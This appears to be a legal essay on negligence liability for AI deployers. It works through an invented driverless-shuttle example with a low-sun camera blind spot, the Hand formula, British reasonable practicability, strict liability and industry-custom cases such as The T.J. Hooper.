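Ramakrishnan's worry, that liability may deter developers from investigating and disclosing risks, applies to deployers too. The argument has four premises:

1. A company that knew about a danger is more likely to lose in court, and to pay punitive damages, than one that did not.
2. Test reports and written warnings are the easiest way to prove what a company knew.
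3. Companies take this into account when they decide how much to test and what to write down.
4. The law leaves them largely free to test and write as little as they like.

If all four are true, companies will test less and write less down, and more shuttles will drive into low sun without anyone having checked what the cameras can see.

The premise about proof is right, at least in the United States, where claimants can obtain a company's internal documents before trial. Och writes that claimants may even use a company's AI policies as evidence of the standard it should have met. She still advises companies to adopt such policies, provided they are realistic and staff follow them.

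General Motors is an example of a company that avoided writing things down. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) describes how it handled a faulty ignition switch linked to thirteen deaths. The company had told officials to avoid the word "defect", and a 315-page report it commissioned mentioned no safety studies of the switch. Viscusi, an economist and law professor, thinks this culture was probably a reaction to earlier verdicts against car makers that had compared the cost of safety measures with the lives they would save. He infers this from the history, and a large company could have other reasons to avoid discussing its mistakes.

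The earlier verdicts were large. A Georgia jury awarded $101 million in punitive damages against General Motors over a truck's fuel tanks, after hearing about an internal analysis of fuel fires. Viscusi reports that jurors interviewed afterwards kept repeating "they knew". In a South Carolina case over a minivan's door latch, a jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages against Chrysler, which had considered a fix costing 50 cents per vehicle. Neither punitive award survived on appeal, so the companies eventually paid less than the juries awarded, though a company may fear the publicity and legal fees almost as much as the damages.

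### Viscusi's experiments with mock jurors

Viscusi tested the idea on 489 people eligible for jury service, and on another 206 in a follow-up. They all read about a car maker that could have prevented ten expected deaths by changing an electrical system. The company had decided against the change, which would have cost $40 million, or $4 million per life saved. Courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and the company had fixed later models. Participants decided whether to add punitive damages and how much. Different groups read different accounts of what the company had done beforehand.

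| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No risk analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer, which the company did not use | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how similar ones had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

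US road safety regulators used the $3 million figure at the time. The company that adopted it made the most careful calculation in the first study and received the heaviest punishment. Viscusi suggests that participants treated the company's figure as a starting point that their award had to exceed. In a published response, *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun thought the finding should surprise nobody after the outcry over the Ford Pinto, for which Ford had rejected an eleven-dollar safety change on cost grounds.

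The results are less clear on how often people would punish the company. The abstract of Viscusi's *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000) states that risk analyses made punitive awards more frequent, but the 2015 account reports only larger awards, with no change in frequency. Skipping the analysis gave a company little protection, since 85% of participants wanted to punish the company that had done none.

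These experiments also tested a narrower claim than the objection makes. Participants punished companies for setting a price on lives and then leaving the danger in place. No participant read about a company that found a blind spot, recorded it and slowed its vehicles. Even the company with no analysis "thought there might be some risk", so the study did not compare knowledge with ignorance. Its results give a company good reason to fear a memo explaining why it kept the seven o'clock departure, but they provide little evidence about a memo explaining why it cancelled that departure.

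### Four replies

Constructive knowledge is the most direct way to reduce the incentive to avoid testing. A company gains little by skipping a test if a court will assume it knew what the test would have shown. This works well for obvious tests, such as driving into the sun, but less well for unusual ones. The claimant must still prove what the missing test would have found, perhaps years later and after several software updates. If the company had run the test, the results would already provide that proof, so some incentive to avoid testing remains.

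Courts can also treat the failure to test as careless in itself, and the Hand formula gives a rough idea of how much testing to expect. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that its cameras have a serious low-sun failure, and that finding one would prevent £300,000 in harm, net of the cost of precautions. A test that would reliably find it is then worth 10% of £300,000, or £30,000. If a week of sunrise trials costs £5,000, omitting them is negligent. Estimating the 10% before any testing is difficult, but published results for similar systems are the natural place to start.

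Protection for good-faith testing would make records less risky for companies to keep. American federal courts already refuse to admit a repair made after an accident as proof of earlier negligence, partly so that companies are not afraid to make repairs. Viscusi proposes a similar safe harbour for risk analyses that follow the US government's methods. If an analysis showed that a safety measure would cost more than it was worth, the company could use the analysis in its defence, but the injured person could not introduce it as evidence. The company would lose this protection if the analysis showed that the measure was worth its cost and the company left it out anyway.

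This proposal should not protect test results on perceptual blind spots, because the woman on the crossing needs them to show what the company could have prevented. A safe harbour that hid them would weaken her claim and keep other operators from learning about the blind spots. Protecting only the company's cost-benefit calculation would do less damage, but that calculation depends on an estimate of how often the cameras miss people, and she would need to be able to challenge that estimate.

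Penalties for concealment give companies a financial reason to disclose defects, if the penalties are large enough. General Motors paid $35 million, the legal maximum, for failing to report the ignition defect. Viscusi argues that the total a company pays for each death should equal the value regulators place on preventing one, divided by the chance of catching the company. At $9.1 million per life, General Motors would pay about $118 million for the thirteen deaths if detection were certain, and nearly $1.2 billion if the chance of detection were one in ten.

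Under the Digital Omnibus, the EU's AI Office can fine companies it supervises for answering its requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Courts hearing product claims in the EU can presume a defect when a producer withholds relevant evidence. Both rules deter companies from hiding test results, but neither affects a company that never ran the test, so they work best alongside a duty to test.

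### Judging past decisions in hindsight

Courts must judge a deployer by what it could have known at the time. In *Roe*, Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at "the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles". People find this difficult. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked participants about a city's precautions against flooding. Three-quarters of those who judged before any flood thought a flood was too unlikely to justify further precautions. A majority of those who judged after a flood thought the city had been negligent not to take them. A procedure designed to reduce this hindsight bias made no significant difference.

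Researchers disagree about how badly this affects real juries. Hastie and Viscusi concluded from a hypothetical railway accident that jurors could not avoid hindsight when setting punitive damages. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, argued that their work failed to make the case for reform, and Hastie and Viscusi replied in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards* that he had misdescribed it. Judges may do somewhat better. Viscusi, in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, compared state judges with almost 500 potential jurors and found the judges less prone to mistaken beliefs about risk. The jurors' errors in applying negligence rules were especially large for unlikely accidents with heavy losses, a description that fits a shuttle hitting a pedestrian.

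Fathom, an American AI policy group, argues that fast-moving technology makes the problem worse. A jury might have to decide whether a company chose reasonable tests ten years earlier, when the field was new and unsettled. By then the technology would have changed so much that other companies would learn little from the verdict about what to do next. This is one of Fathom's reasons for wanting experts to keep the standards of care up to date.

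The argument from hindsight is weaker for a documented blind spot than for AI in general. If a dated manual warned about low sun, a juror can see that the company had the warning before the accident without reconstructing the state of computer vision at the time. Hindsight is a greater danger in cases of constructive knowledge. After a collision, jurors may think the company should obviously have heeded a technical paper that hardly anyone had read, or run a test that nobody had thought of. A company can partly protect itself by recording, before the service starts, which sources it checked, what it asked the supplier and why it chose the tests it ran.

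## Reasonable care as a weighing of risk against precaution

Once the shuttle company knows that its cameras miss people in low sun, it has to decide how much to spend on the problem. Under the Hand formula, the most that negligence law requires it to spend depends on what a precaution costs and how much harm it prevents.

### The barge with nobody aboard

The formula comes from a dispute over a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* was moored at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. Two men from a tug carelessly adjusted its mooring lines before moving another barge nearby. The *Anna C* broke loose and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The bargee, its attendant, had gone ashore 21 hours before it broke loose.

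In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), the Second Circuit had to decide whether a barge owner with a good claim over the handling of the mooring lines had also been careless and should bear part of the loss. Judge Hand reviewed a century of decisions about unattended barges and found no general rule. He thought there could not be one, because the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away, the gravity of the injury if it did, and the burden of adequate precautions. He expressed these three factors in algebra but did not assign them numbers.

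Hand reasoned instead that the danger varies "with the place and time", and is greater when a storm threatens or when tugs are constantly shifting barges around a crowded harbour. He weighed this against the burden on the bargee, writing that the barge must not be the bargee's prison. He held only that, in a harbour busy with wartime traffic, the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours unless the man had an excuse for being away. He left open whether anyone had to be there at night. The owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

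Low sun makes a shuttle more dangerous for a limited period that the operator can predict, much as a storm does with a moored barge.

American juries seldom hear the formula itself, but the weighing is more explicit in product cases. Mukherjee and Chang explain that under the risk-utility test, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks.

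### One precaution at a time

Economists restated the formula so that it applies to each additional precaution. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, gave a standard version. Let *x* be the amount of care a seller takes, *c*(*x*) the cost of producing one unit with that much care, and *l*(*x*) the accident losses to expect from that unit. The best level of care is the one that minimises

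*c*(*x*) + *l*(*x*)

At the minimum, *c*′(*x*) = −*l*′(*x*), so the last dollar spent on care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. Shavell assumes that each further step of care prevents less harm than the step before, so beyond that point extra care costs more than it saves.

For a deployer, this means comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would still prevent after the other precautions are in place. A sensor that is worth its cost on a shuttle with no other protection may not be worth it on a shuttle with a driver aboard.

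### The shuttle company's figures

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the company has grown, and its fleet now runs 5 million miles a year, 200,000 of them in low sun. Its shuttles cause 0.5 serious injuries per million miles in ordinary conditions and 10 in low sun, where human drivers cause 2. Each serious injury counts as $1 million of harm.

The company should expect 2.4 serious injuries a year in ordinary conditions and 2 in low sun. The 4% of miles traveled in low sun therefore account for 45% of the injuries.

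Putting human drivers in charge whenever the sun is low would cost $600,000 a year. It would reduce injuries over those 200,000 miles from 2 to 0.4, preventing $1.6 million in harm. Because the precaution costs much less than the harm it would prevent, omitting it is negligent.

The company could also fit an extra sensor for $900,000 a year. With drivers at the wheel, only 0.4 low-sun injuries remain, so the sensor could prevent at most $400,000 of harm, and reasonable care does not require it. This holds even though a claimant's lawyer might present the two precautions as a package that costs $1.5 million and could prevent $2 million of harm, because adding the sensor would still cost more than the additional harm it could prevent.

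The order in which the company considers the precautions also matters. If it considered the sensor first, and the sensor prevented every low-sun injury, the company would not need drivers. The table adds the cost of each option to the harm that would remain.

| Low-sun precaution | Yearly cost | Injuries left | Cost plus remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2.0 | $2.0 million |
| Human drivers | $600,000 | 0.4 | $1.0 million |
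| Sensor that prevents 80% of injuries | $900,000 | 0.4 | $1.3 million |
| Sensor that prevents every injury | $900,000 | 0 | $0.9 million |
| Human drivers and a perfect sensor | $1.5 million | 0 | $1.5 million |

A perfect sensor is slightly better than the drivers, but an imperfect one must prevent at least 95% of the injuries to be better. The company has no reason to expect that rate until it has tested the sensor in glare.

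### What documentation changes

Without the manual, the same company with the same fleet and injuries would know only that it had 4.4 serious injuries in 5 million miles. At the $3 a mile used in the low-sun calculation, human drivers for the whole service would cost $15 million a year. Even perfect driving could prevent only $4.4 million of harm, so the company would not be negligent for leaving them out.

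Because the manual describes the blind spot in low sun, the company can pay for drivers on only 4% of the miles and avoid more than a third of all its injuries. The description also makes the fleet's average injury rate a weak defence. At 0.88 injuries per million miles, the shuttles might well be safer overall than human drivers, but the company could still have prevented 1.6 injuries at low cost.

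A manual may describe the dangerous condition without giving a probability. "The cameras can miss pedestrians in low sun" could mean they miss one in five or one in ten thousand. A trial with a dummy gives a miss rate, which the company must combine with how often people cross in front of its shuttles and how often they jump clear to estimate the risk of injury. The company's accident record is a poor substitute because, even if the true rate were 10 injuries per million miles, the company would have about a one-in-seven chance of going a year without a low-sun injury.

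Mukherjee and Chang argue that an AI system's internal risk assessments can also supply the probabilities and losses that the Hand formula needs, and that claimants could obtain these assessments as evidence. If the shuttles' logs showed the software's confidence dropping every sunny morning, they would be useful evidence for a claimant. Such logs would help less with undetected degradation, in which the software wrongly registers an empty road with high confidence.

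### When the answer changes

Each input in the shuttle calculation is an estimate, and a modest error in some of them would reverse the result.

| Change to the example | New result |
|---|---|
| Drivers cost more than $1.6 million a year | Drivers not required |
| Shuttles cause fewer than 5 injuries per million miles in low sun | Drivers not required |
| Each injury counts as less than $375,000 | Drivers not required |
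| A perfect sensor costs less than $400,000 a year | Sensor required as well as drivers |
| Each injury counts as more than $2.25 million | A perfect $900,000 sensor required as well as drivers |

The value of an injury is the easiest of these to get wrong. Suppose one in six of the serious injuries were fatal, and each death were valued at $9.1 million, the figure Viscusi used in his calculations about General Motors. The average value of an injury would rise to $2.35 million, and the company would need the sensor too. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, advises companies to vary their assumptions in this way, especially when they are using the figures to show that they need not do more.

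Sometimes the only adequate precaution is not to deploy. Suppose the shuttles have no driver's seat and no available sensor copes with glare. The company can then prevent low-sun injuries only by cancelling the low-sun departures. Cancelling would cost the company and its passengers, say, $700,000 a year. If the passengers switched to vehicles with human drivers, those vehicles would cause about 0.4 injuries, so cancelling would avert 1.6. Running the low-sun departures would be negligent.

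A blind spot that the company cannot confine to particular hours could rule out the whole service. If the cameras missed people in dark clothing, and the rate of serious injuries were 10 per million miles all day, the fleet would cause 50 a year, compared with 10 for human drivers at 2 per million. The additional harm, $40 million a year, would exceed the service's annual value of $20 million, and the company would have to keep the shuttles off the road until somebody fixed the cameras.

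Cheap precautions nearly always look justified when weighed against the risk. A warning sign at the crossing is among the cheapest, but it prevents harm only if people act on it.

### The English test of reasonable practicability

British safety law uses a different balance that favours the precaution. It goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 1949 after an unsupported section of a mine roadway fell and killed a miner. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary by an English advice charity, the Coal Mines Act 1911 imposed an absolute duty to secure the roof and sides of such roadways, and a mine owner could escape liability only by proving that doing so was not "reasonably practicable".

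The Board argued that shoring up every roadway would cost too much. The court replied that the Board had to shore up only the roadways that needed it, and the Board had never worked out which those were. The same objection would apply to the shuttle company if it defended itself by citing the $15 million it would cost to use drivers for the whole day.

Lord Justice Asquith described the test as a computation that weighs the risk against the sacrifice of money, time or trouble. The owner would succeed if there was a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. Unlike B < PL, this test puts the burden of proof on the defendant and can require a precaution that costs more than the harm it prevents.

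Similar wording now governs the general duties in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which protect members of the public as well as employees. Breaching these duties carries criminal penalties, but the woman on the crossing could not sue for a breach, so her claim would still depend on ordinary negligence.

HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for the regulator's staff, explains how inspectors apply the test. They presume that a company should adopt a precaution unless the company shows that the cost would be grossly disproportionate. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would obviously be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people obviously would not. Inspectors should press for stronger controls if sound evidence shows that a hazard is much more dangerous than people had thought, and accept weaker ones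 if it shows that the hazard is much less dangerous. A documented blind spot could therefore tighten the company's obligations, and a software update that fixed it could relax them.

Neither HSE nor the courts have fixed how large a disproportion is "gross". HSE's nuclear inspectors start from rules of thumb from a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. Under these, a precaution's cost can be up to three times its benefit for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public before the disproportion is gross. In the shuttle example, the additional sensor costs at least 2.25 times what it saves. If it saves the full $400,000, the company could leave it out under a factor of two but would have to fit it under a factor of ten.

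The legal basis for this weighting is weaker than HSE's guidance might suggest. Elliott and Appleby, in *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, point out that the court in *Edwards* had too little evidence to do the calculation, so gross disproportion did not decide the case. When the House of Lords considered the same words in *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), none of the judges used the phrase "gross disproportion". A hidden geological fault had brought down part of a mine roof, and the mine owner won. Lord Reid noted that such falls were very rare, that props would have been expensive and far from fully protective, and that they might have created a false sense of security.

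The UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group* (2011) cast more doubt on the weighting. The case concerned knitting workers with hearing loss, and the employers won by three votes to two. Lord Mance called a requirement of substantial disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, although he did not need to settle the point. He thought the factors relevant to reasonable practicability largely matched those relevant to negligence. O'Leary, in *Factory fit*, reads the majority as requiring disproportion but not gross disproportion, while the two dissenting judges kept the gross disproportion requirement.

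Elliott and Appleby also find it illogical that a company could commit a crime by omitting a precaution that negligence law would not require. They think a conviction should require a more serious lapse than an award of damages. That is a strong point about criminal law, but it leaves open whether an ordinary cost comparison is the right test in a civil suit.

The majority in *Baker* allowed employers two years to introduce hearing protection after they knew, or should have known, enough about the risk. That period reflected the work involved. A shuttle company might reasonably need months to fit and test a sensor, but it can cancel a seven o'clock departure the same day, and the long wait for the sensor makes cancelling more necessary.

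### When one group bears the blind spot

Some critics reject the weighing itself. The European Commission argued that the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" made British law weaker than EU safety law required. HSE's *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007) reported that the European Court of Justice upheld the phrase. ETUI-REHS, a European trade union research institute, had criticised it by citing the case of two road workers who died after moving a lighting tower into overhead power cables. A court acquitted their employer because it had done what was reasonably practicable.

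The philosophical objection starts from the fact that the people who save money are not the people who get hurt. The woman on the crossing gains nothing from the $900,000 the company saves by omitting the sensor, and she never agreed to the bargain. A thousand commuters could not justify breaking her leg on purpose by showing that their combined convenience was worth more than $1 million. Defenders of her rights ask why the company may treat a risk to her body as one more business cost. The mock jurors in Viscusi's experiments, who punished a car maker for putting a price on lives, may have had a similar thought.

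The usual answer is that no one could drive or run a hospital if every imposed risk were a wrong. Most people both cross roads and ride along them, so over a lifetime they get cheaper transport in return for a little danger. The legal theorist George Fletcher made this reciprocity central to his account of tort law in 1972. He thought people should be liable for harm from nonreciprocal risks, meaning risks much greater than those their victims impose on them.

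Reciprocity fails when the harm from a blind spot falls on one group. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the cameras often miss wheelchair users, and that this causes 0.3 serious injuries a year. Each year, fixing it would cost $1.2 million and prevent $300,000 of harm. A simple application of the Hand formula would not require the company to fix it, and would give the same result if the 0.3 injuries were spread at random among everyone near the route.

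The same total risk is one in 100,000 a year for each person when spread over 30,000 residents, but about one in 333 when concentrated on 100 wheelchair users. The wheelchair users pose hardly any danger to the shuttles in return, and many of them cannot avoid the route. Road workers could be in a similar position, since AAA found that high-visibility clothing sometimes stopped cars from detecting a pedestrian at night.

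English negligence law requires extra care towards people the defendant knows are vulnerable. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council*, a garage worker who was blind in one eye lost the sight of the other when a chip of metal flew into it. In 1950 the House of Lords held that his employer, which knew about his eyesight, should have given him goggles, even if it did not owe them to workers with two good eyes. The Hand formula can explain that result, because losing an only eye is a greater loss, but it cannot explain why the company should do more for 100 wheelchair users than for 30,000 residents when the expected number and severity of injuries are the same.

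HSE's approach comes closer, because the acceptable ratio of cost to benefit rises with the risk to each individual. The wheelchair precaution costs four times what it saves, which is above the factor of two for low public risks but below the factor of ten for high ones. Inspectors might therefore require it for the concentrated risk but not for the scattered one. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* also sets tolerability limits, which are levels of individual risk that a company should not normally exceed, whatever the benefits to others. Discrimination law may give wheelchair users further protection.

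Some trade-off between safety and cost seems unavoidable, so the objection is more convincing as a limit on the Hand formula than as a replacement for it. A careful deployer would estimate the risk to a person in the most exposed group as well as the total number of injuries. Otherwise the smallest groups will tend to get the least protection, because they have too few members for their injuries to add up to the cost of a precaution.

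### How much service to run

Even if the company puts drivers aboard in low sun and takes every other precaution the Hand formula requires, its shuttles will still cause 2.8 serious injuries a year. The company will not have to pay for these injuries under negligence law, because it has not been careless. Its fares do not include the cost of this harm, which comes to 56 cents a mile.

Shavell's 1980 article explains the consequence with taxis. If taxi drivers can avoid all liability by driving carefully, their fares cover their own costs but not the injuries to pedestrians. Fares are then too low, people take too many taxis, and careful drivers cause too many accidents. Under strict liability, drivers would pay for every injury they caused, even when they drove carefully. They would still take the right amount of care, since that would reduce what they paid, but they would also have to raise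 their fares, and people would take fewer taxis.

The shuttle company faces the same choice when it considers a new midday route of 300,000 miles a year. At 0.5 injuries per million miles, the route would cause $150,000 of harm a year on average. If the route would earn $100,000 in profit, the company will open it under a negligence rule but not under strict liability. Society is better off without the route unless it is worth at least $50,000 more to passengers than they pay in fares.

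Courts could close this gap by asking whether a defendant ran too many miles. Shavell thinks they avoid the question because they would need to know how much people ought to drive, or how much an industry ought to produce. He adds in a footnote that courts can be expected to treat the level of activity as part of due care where the right level is easy to see. A documented blind spot makes the right level easier to see. A court could decide that the company should not have run a particular shuttle trip facing the sun, even if it could not say how many shuttle routes a town needs.

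The same reasoning applies to safety research, which courts also find hard to judge. A company liable only for carelessness has little financial reason to look for a blind spot that no reasonable test would reveal. Under strict liability, it pays for the resulting injuries whether or not it knew about the blind spot, so it saves money by finding the cause early and has much less incentive to avoid testing.

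Shavell's model also offers some support for the British weighting. He shows that if courts cannot control the amount of an activity, they should usually demand more care than the cost comparison alone would justify. The extra care prevents some accidents directly and discourages some of the activity by making it more expensive. The argument gives no particular ratio, and Shavell was not writing about British safety law.

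Shavell's case for strict liability depends on who can most usefully change their behaviour. Pedestrians who knew a company would always compensate them might walk more than they should, even if they crossed carefully. No liability rule can give both sides the right incentive, because that would require each to bear the whole loss. But crossing a road is part of ordinary life, while running driverless shuttles is a distinctive activity that a company chooses. He uses much the same contrast to explain why the law already imposes strict liability for ultrahazardous activities and for keeping wild animals.

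Several scholars favour strict liability for AI more generally. *Acting with AI* (2026) cites David Vladeck's argument that it may be the only stable way to allocate responsibility for advanced systems. Rebecca Crootof, reviewing Bryan Choi's *AI Malpractice* for Jotwell in 2024, agreed with Choi that it is the best standard for the near term. Choi reasoned that the field is still young and that AI developers do not yet provide an essential service. The second claim is harder to maintain now that more than a billion people use AI.

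Strict liability could make matters worse if it applied only to the shuttles. Suppose cars with human drivers cause 1 serious injury per million miles in ordinary conditions, twice the shuttles' rate, but drivers pay only when they are careless. The shuttle company would have to add 50 cents a mile to its fares, while drivers would cause a dollar of harm per mile and pay for only part of it. Some passengers would switch to the more dangerous cars. Shavell's 1980 model also leaves out the cost of running the legal system, which could rise if every injury led to a claim.

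Shavell (2020) reached a different conclusion in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, which considers a future in which nearly all vehicles drive themselves. He found that ordinary strict liability for manufacturers would leave accident risks largely unchanged, and proposed strict liability with the damages paid to the state. That may be a good way to discourage accidents, but the woman with the broken leg would need compensation from somewhere else. Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* sets out a proposal that prioritizes compensation instead, through a US national fund that would compensate injured people without proof of fault and charge the cost to manufacturers.

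Great Britain has already adopted a form of strict liability for such accidents. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if a vehicle that legally counts as self-driving injures someone while driving itself, its insurer must compensate them, whether or not anyone was careless. The insurer can then claim against others who are liable for the accident, such as the supplier of a defective camera system. If the shuttle qualified, the woman could collect her damages without having to argue about the manual, which the insurer and the supplier could dispute later.

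## Industry custom and available technology: The T.J. Hooper and later cases

To apply the Hand formula, a court must estimate costs and probabilities. Defendants often prefer the simpler argument that nobody else in the business takes the precaution either. If no other shuttle operator had fitted a second sensor to cope with low sun, the company would say it had been as careful as its competitors. American courts have rarely accepted this as a complete defense since 1932, when Judge Hand decided *The T.J. Hooper*. Both American and English courts have been much more willing to accept it from doctors.

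### Two tugs without working radios

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were each towing three coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered, at about midnight on 8 March in fair weather. By noon the next day a gale was blowing. The last barge in each tow leaked, its pumps failed, and it sank off New Jersey after rescuers took off the crew.

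The government weather bureau broadcast forecasts from Arlington at ten every morning and evening. The forecast on the evening of 8 March predicted winds "becoming fresh to strong", but neither tug received it. The only radios on board belonged to the masters, and the radios were out of order. According to Hand's opinion in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), only one line supplied its tugs with radios, and the others left it to their crews.

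The tug owner's best defence was that the industry had not yet generally adopted radios. Hand answered that common practice is usually prudent, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices. He wrote that an industry cannot set its own test and that courts must in the end decide what care is required. He upheld the ruling that the tug owner shared liability with the owner of the leaky barges.

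Lawyers often quote that passage, but Hand did not need it to decide the case. He also found no custom of carrying radios, because some tugs had them and some did not. He reasoned that when some owners have thought a device necessary, a court can at least say that they were right and the others "too slack".

### Why the radio was an easy case

The radio had few drawbacks as a precaution. A new sensor or a detection model may have more.

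| What was true of the radio | Second sensor for shuttles in low sun | AI model that reads chest scans |
|---|---|---|
| It was on sale | Only if the vehicle's software can use it | Usually, once regulators approve it |
| It cost little | Depends on the sensor and the size of the fleet | Installation, checks and training may cost more than the licence |
| It worked if someone maintained it | Unknown until the company tests it in glare | May work well on average and badly for some patients |
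| It gave the crew information they could get in no other way | Yes, if glare blinds the cameras | Partly, since a radiologist also looks |
| It would have changed what the crew did | Yes, if the vehicle brakes in response | Only if the radiologist believes it |

Reliability is the most likely point of dispute. A tug that heeded a false storm warning lost some hours in harbour, but a shuttle that brakes because its sensor reports pedestrians who are not there may throw standing passengers to the floor. Under the Hand formula, those injuries count against the sensor, along with its price. The sensor may also miss the people it is meant to detect.

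Hand had good evidence that a forecast would have changed what the masters did. Four other tows had put in at the Breakwater that afternoon. The first master to do so had heard the substance of the milder morning forecast and seen his barometer fall, and the others followed partly because of his example. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he too would have put in if he had received the evening forecast. Hand remarked that courts seldom have such evidence from impartial experts who faced the same decision at the same time.

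The woman on the crossing would need other evidence in place of those four tows. If she argues that the company should have bought better detection software, experts can run that software on the camera footage from the accident. If she argues that the company should have fitted another sensor, no recording from that sensor exists, so experts would have to restage the crossing with a dummy in similar light.

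Hand also limited his ruling to tugs pulling heavy barges and left open what other vessels had to carry. With half a mile of line behind them, these tugs can hardly manoeuvre, and they need to avoid weather that sturdier ships could sail through. A shuttle company could similarly argue that a sensor its competitors need is unnecessary on a slower vehicle or a fenced route.

### Epstein's defence of custom

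Epstein (1992) argued in *The Path to the T. J. Hooper* that Hand was wrong to give custom less weight. The trial judge had found that radios were almost universal on coastwise tugs, and had held the owner liable for failing to provide what other tugs had. Hand found no custom because he counted only the radios that owners supplied. The owner would have lost on either view, so the case was a poor one in which to announce that courts may overrule an entire trade.

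The disagreement about the facts shows how much depends on how a lawyer describes a custom. If most shuttles on the market carry a second sensor but few operators check that it works, a claimant would say the custom is to have the sensor, and the company would say the custom is not to check it.

Epstein argues more broadly that a custom between parties who deal with each other deserves more respect than a judge's opinion after an accident. A barge owner who valued radios could have hired tugs from the line that supplied them, or demanded a lower price from the others. If hardly anyone did, that is some evidence that radios were not worth the money. The parties also made their choice before the storm, without the judge's hindsight.

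The argument is much weaker when strangers get hurt, as Epstein accepted, because a pedestrian has no contract with the operator and so cannot bargain for another sensor. So even on Epstein's view, the customs of shuttle operators should not protect the company from the woman's claim. A passenger's claim is closer to the barge owner's, but passengers seldom know what sensors a shuttle has and cannot bargain over them.

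### Shower doors and eye tests

Custom can also help the injured person. In July 1976 Vincent Trimarco was getting out of the bath in his New York apartment when the glass door shattered and cut him badly. The door looked like safety glass but was ordinary glass. His expert testified that shatterproof materials had become common around baths since the early 1950s. The landlord's managing agent agreed that since at least 1965 landlords had customarily used plastic or safety glass when installing or replacing a shower enclosure. A jury awarded Trimarco $240,000.

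In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), New York's highest court held that this evidence was enough to support a verdict against the landlord. The opinion, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Custom and Insurance*, explains that a custom reflects the experience of many people, shows that a precaution is practical, and gives others a chance to learn about the safer method. But jurors must still decide whether the custom is reasonable, and they may find that someone who ignored it took enough care. The court still ordered a new trial because the trial judge had let the jury hear about a state law on safety glass that applied only to doors installed after Trimarco's.

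The landlords' custom covered new and replacement doors, but Trimarco's door was old. A shuttle company could face the same problem if every new shuttle has a thermal camera, which detects body heat and does not need daylight, but a shuttle it bought three years ago has none. Under *Trimarco*, a jury could find that the older shuttle had become unreasonably dangerous because of the camera's low price and growing use, even if few companies had added cameras to their older shuttles.

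*Trimarco* gives less weight than *The T.J. Hooper* to precautions that only a few firms take. The trial judge told the jury that one landlord's safer practice does not establish a standard, and the higher court approved. Hand was willing to treat the few tug owners who supplied radios as right and the rest as lax. Developers of driving systems are also divided. Some add radar or laser sensors to their cameras, while Tesla removed radar from its cars. An operator of a camera-only system can call this a reasonable disagreement among engineers, but that argument is much less persuasive if its own manual states that the cameras miss people in low sun.

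In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington State Supreme Court applied Hand's reasoning to doctors. Barbara Helling had consulted the same eye doctors for about nine years, mostly about irritation from contact lenses. At 32 she learned she had glaucoma, which had already permanently damaged her sight. A simple pressure test would have revealed it earlier. Experts for both sides agreed that eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The court nevertheless held the doctors negligent as a matter of law, without leaving the question to a jury, because the test was cheap and harmless and blindness is a severe loss.

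The Washington legislature responded to *Helling* in 1975 with a statute that held doctors to the skill and learning of others in their profession. The Washington court later decided that the statute had not abolished the rule in *Helling*, but few courts elsewhere adopted that rule.

Critics had a good point that the court considered the price of the test but not the cost of investigating false alarms. Suppose the test cost $10 and never missed a case. Finding one patient with glaucoma would mean testing 25,000 people for $250,000, which might be a fair price for saving someone's sight. But if the test also gave a false alarm for 3% of healthy patients, doctors would have to investigate about 750 people without glaucoma for every one who had it. A claimant who argues that a hospital should have bought a detection model needs to account for its false alarms as well as its licence fee.

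The international rules for preventing collisions at sea require ships with working radar to use it properly and allow for its limits, and a separate treaty requires larger ships to carry it. Before radar was compulsory, a claimant could more easily blame a ship for leaving its radar off in fog than for not having one. The Hand formula explains the difference, because switching on radar the owner has already bought adds almost no burden. Airlines faced similar arguments about weather radar until American regulators required it on most airliners. A shuttle company would likewise find it hard to justify disabling a sensor already on the vehicle.

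### Why doctors are different

English courts give more weight to professional practice when judging doctors than Hand gave to industry custom when judging tug owners. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy after his doctors neither gave him a relaxant drug nor had anyone hold him down. Doctors at the time disagreed about both precautions. His claim failed because a doctor is not negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper (Berz, 2026, *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*). That body need not be the majority.

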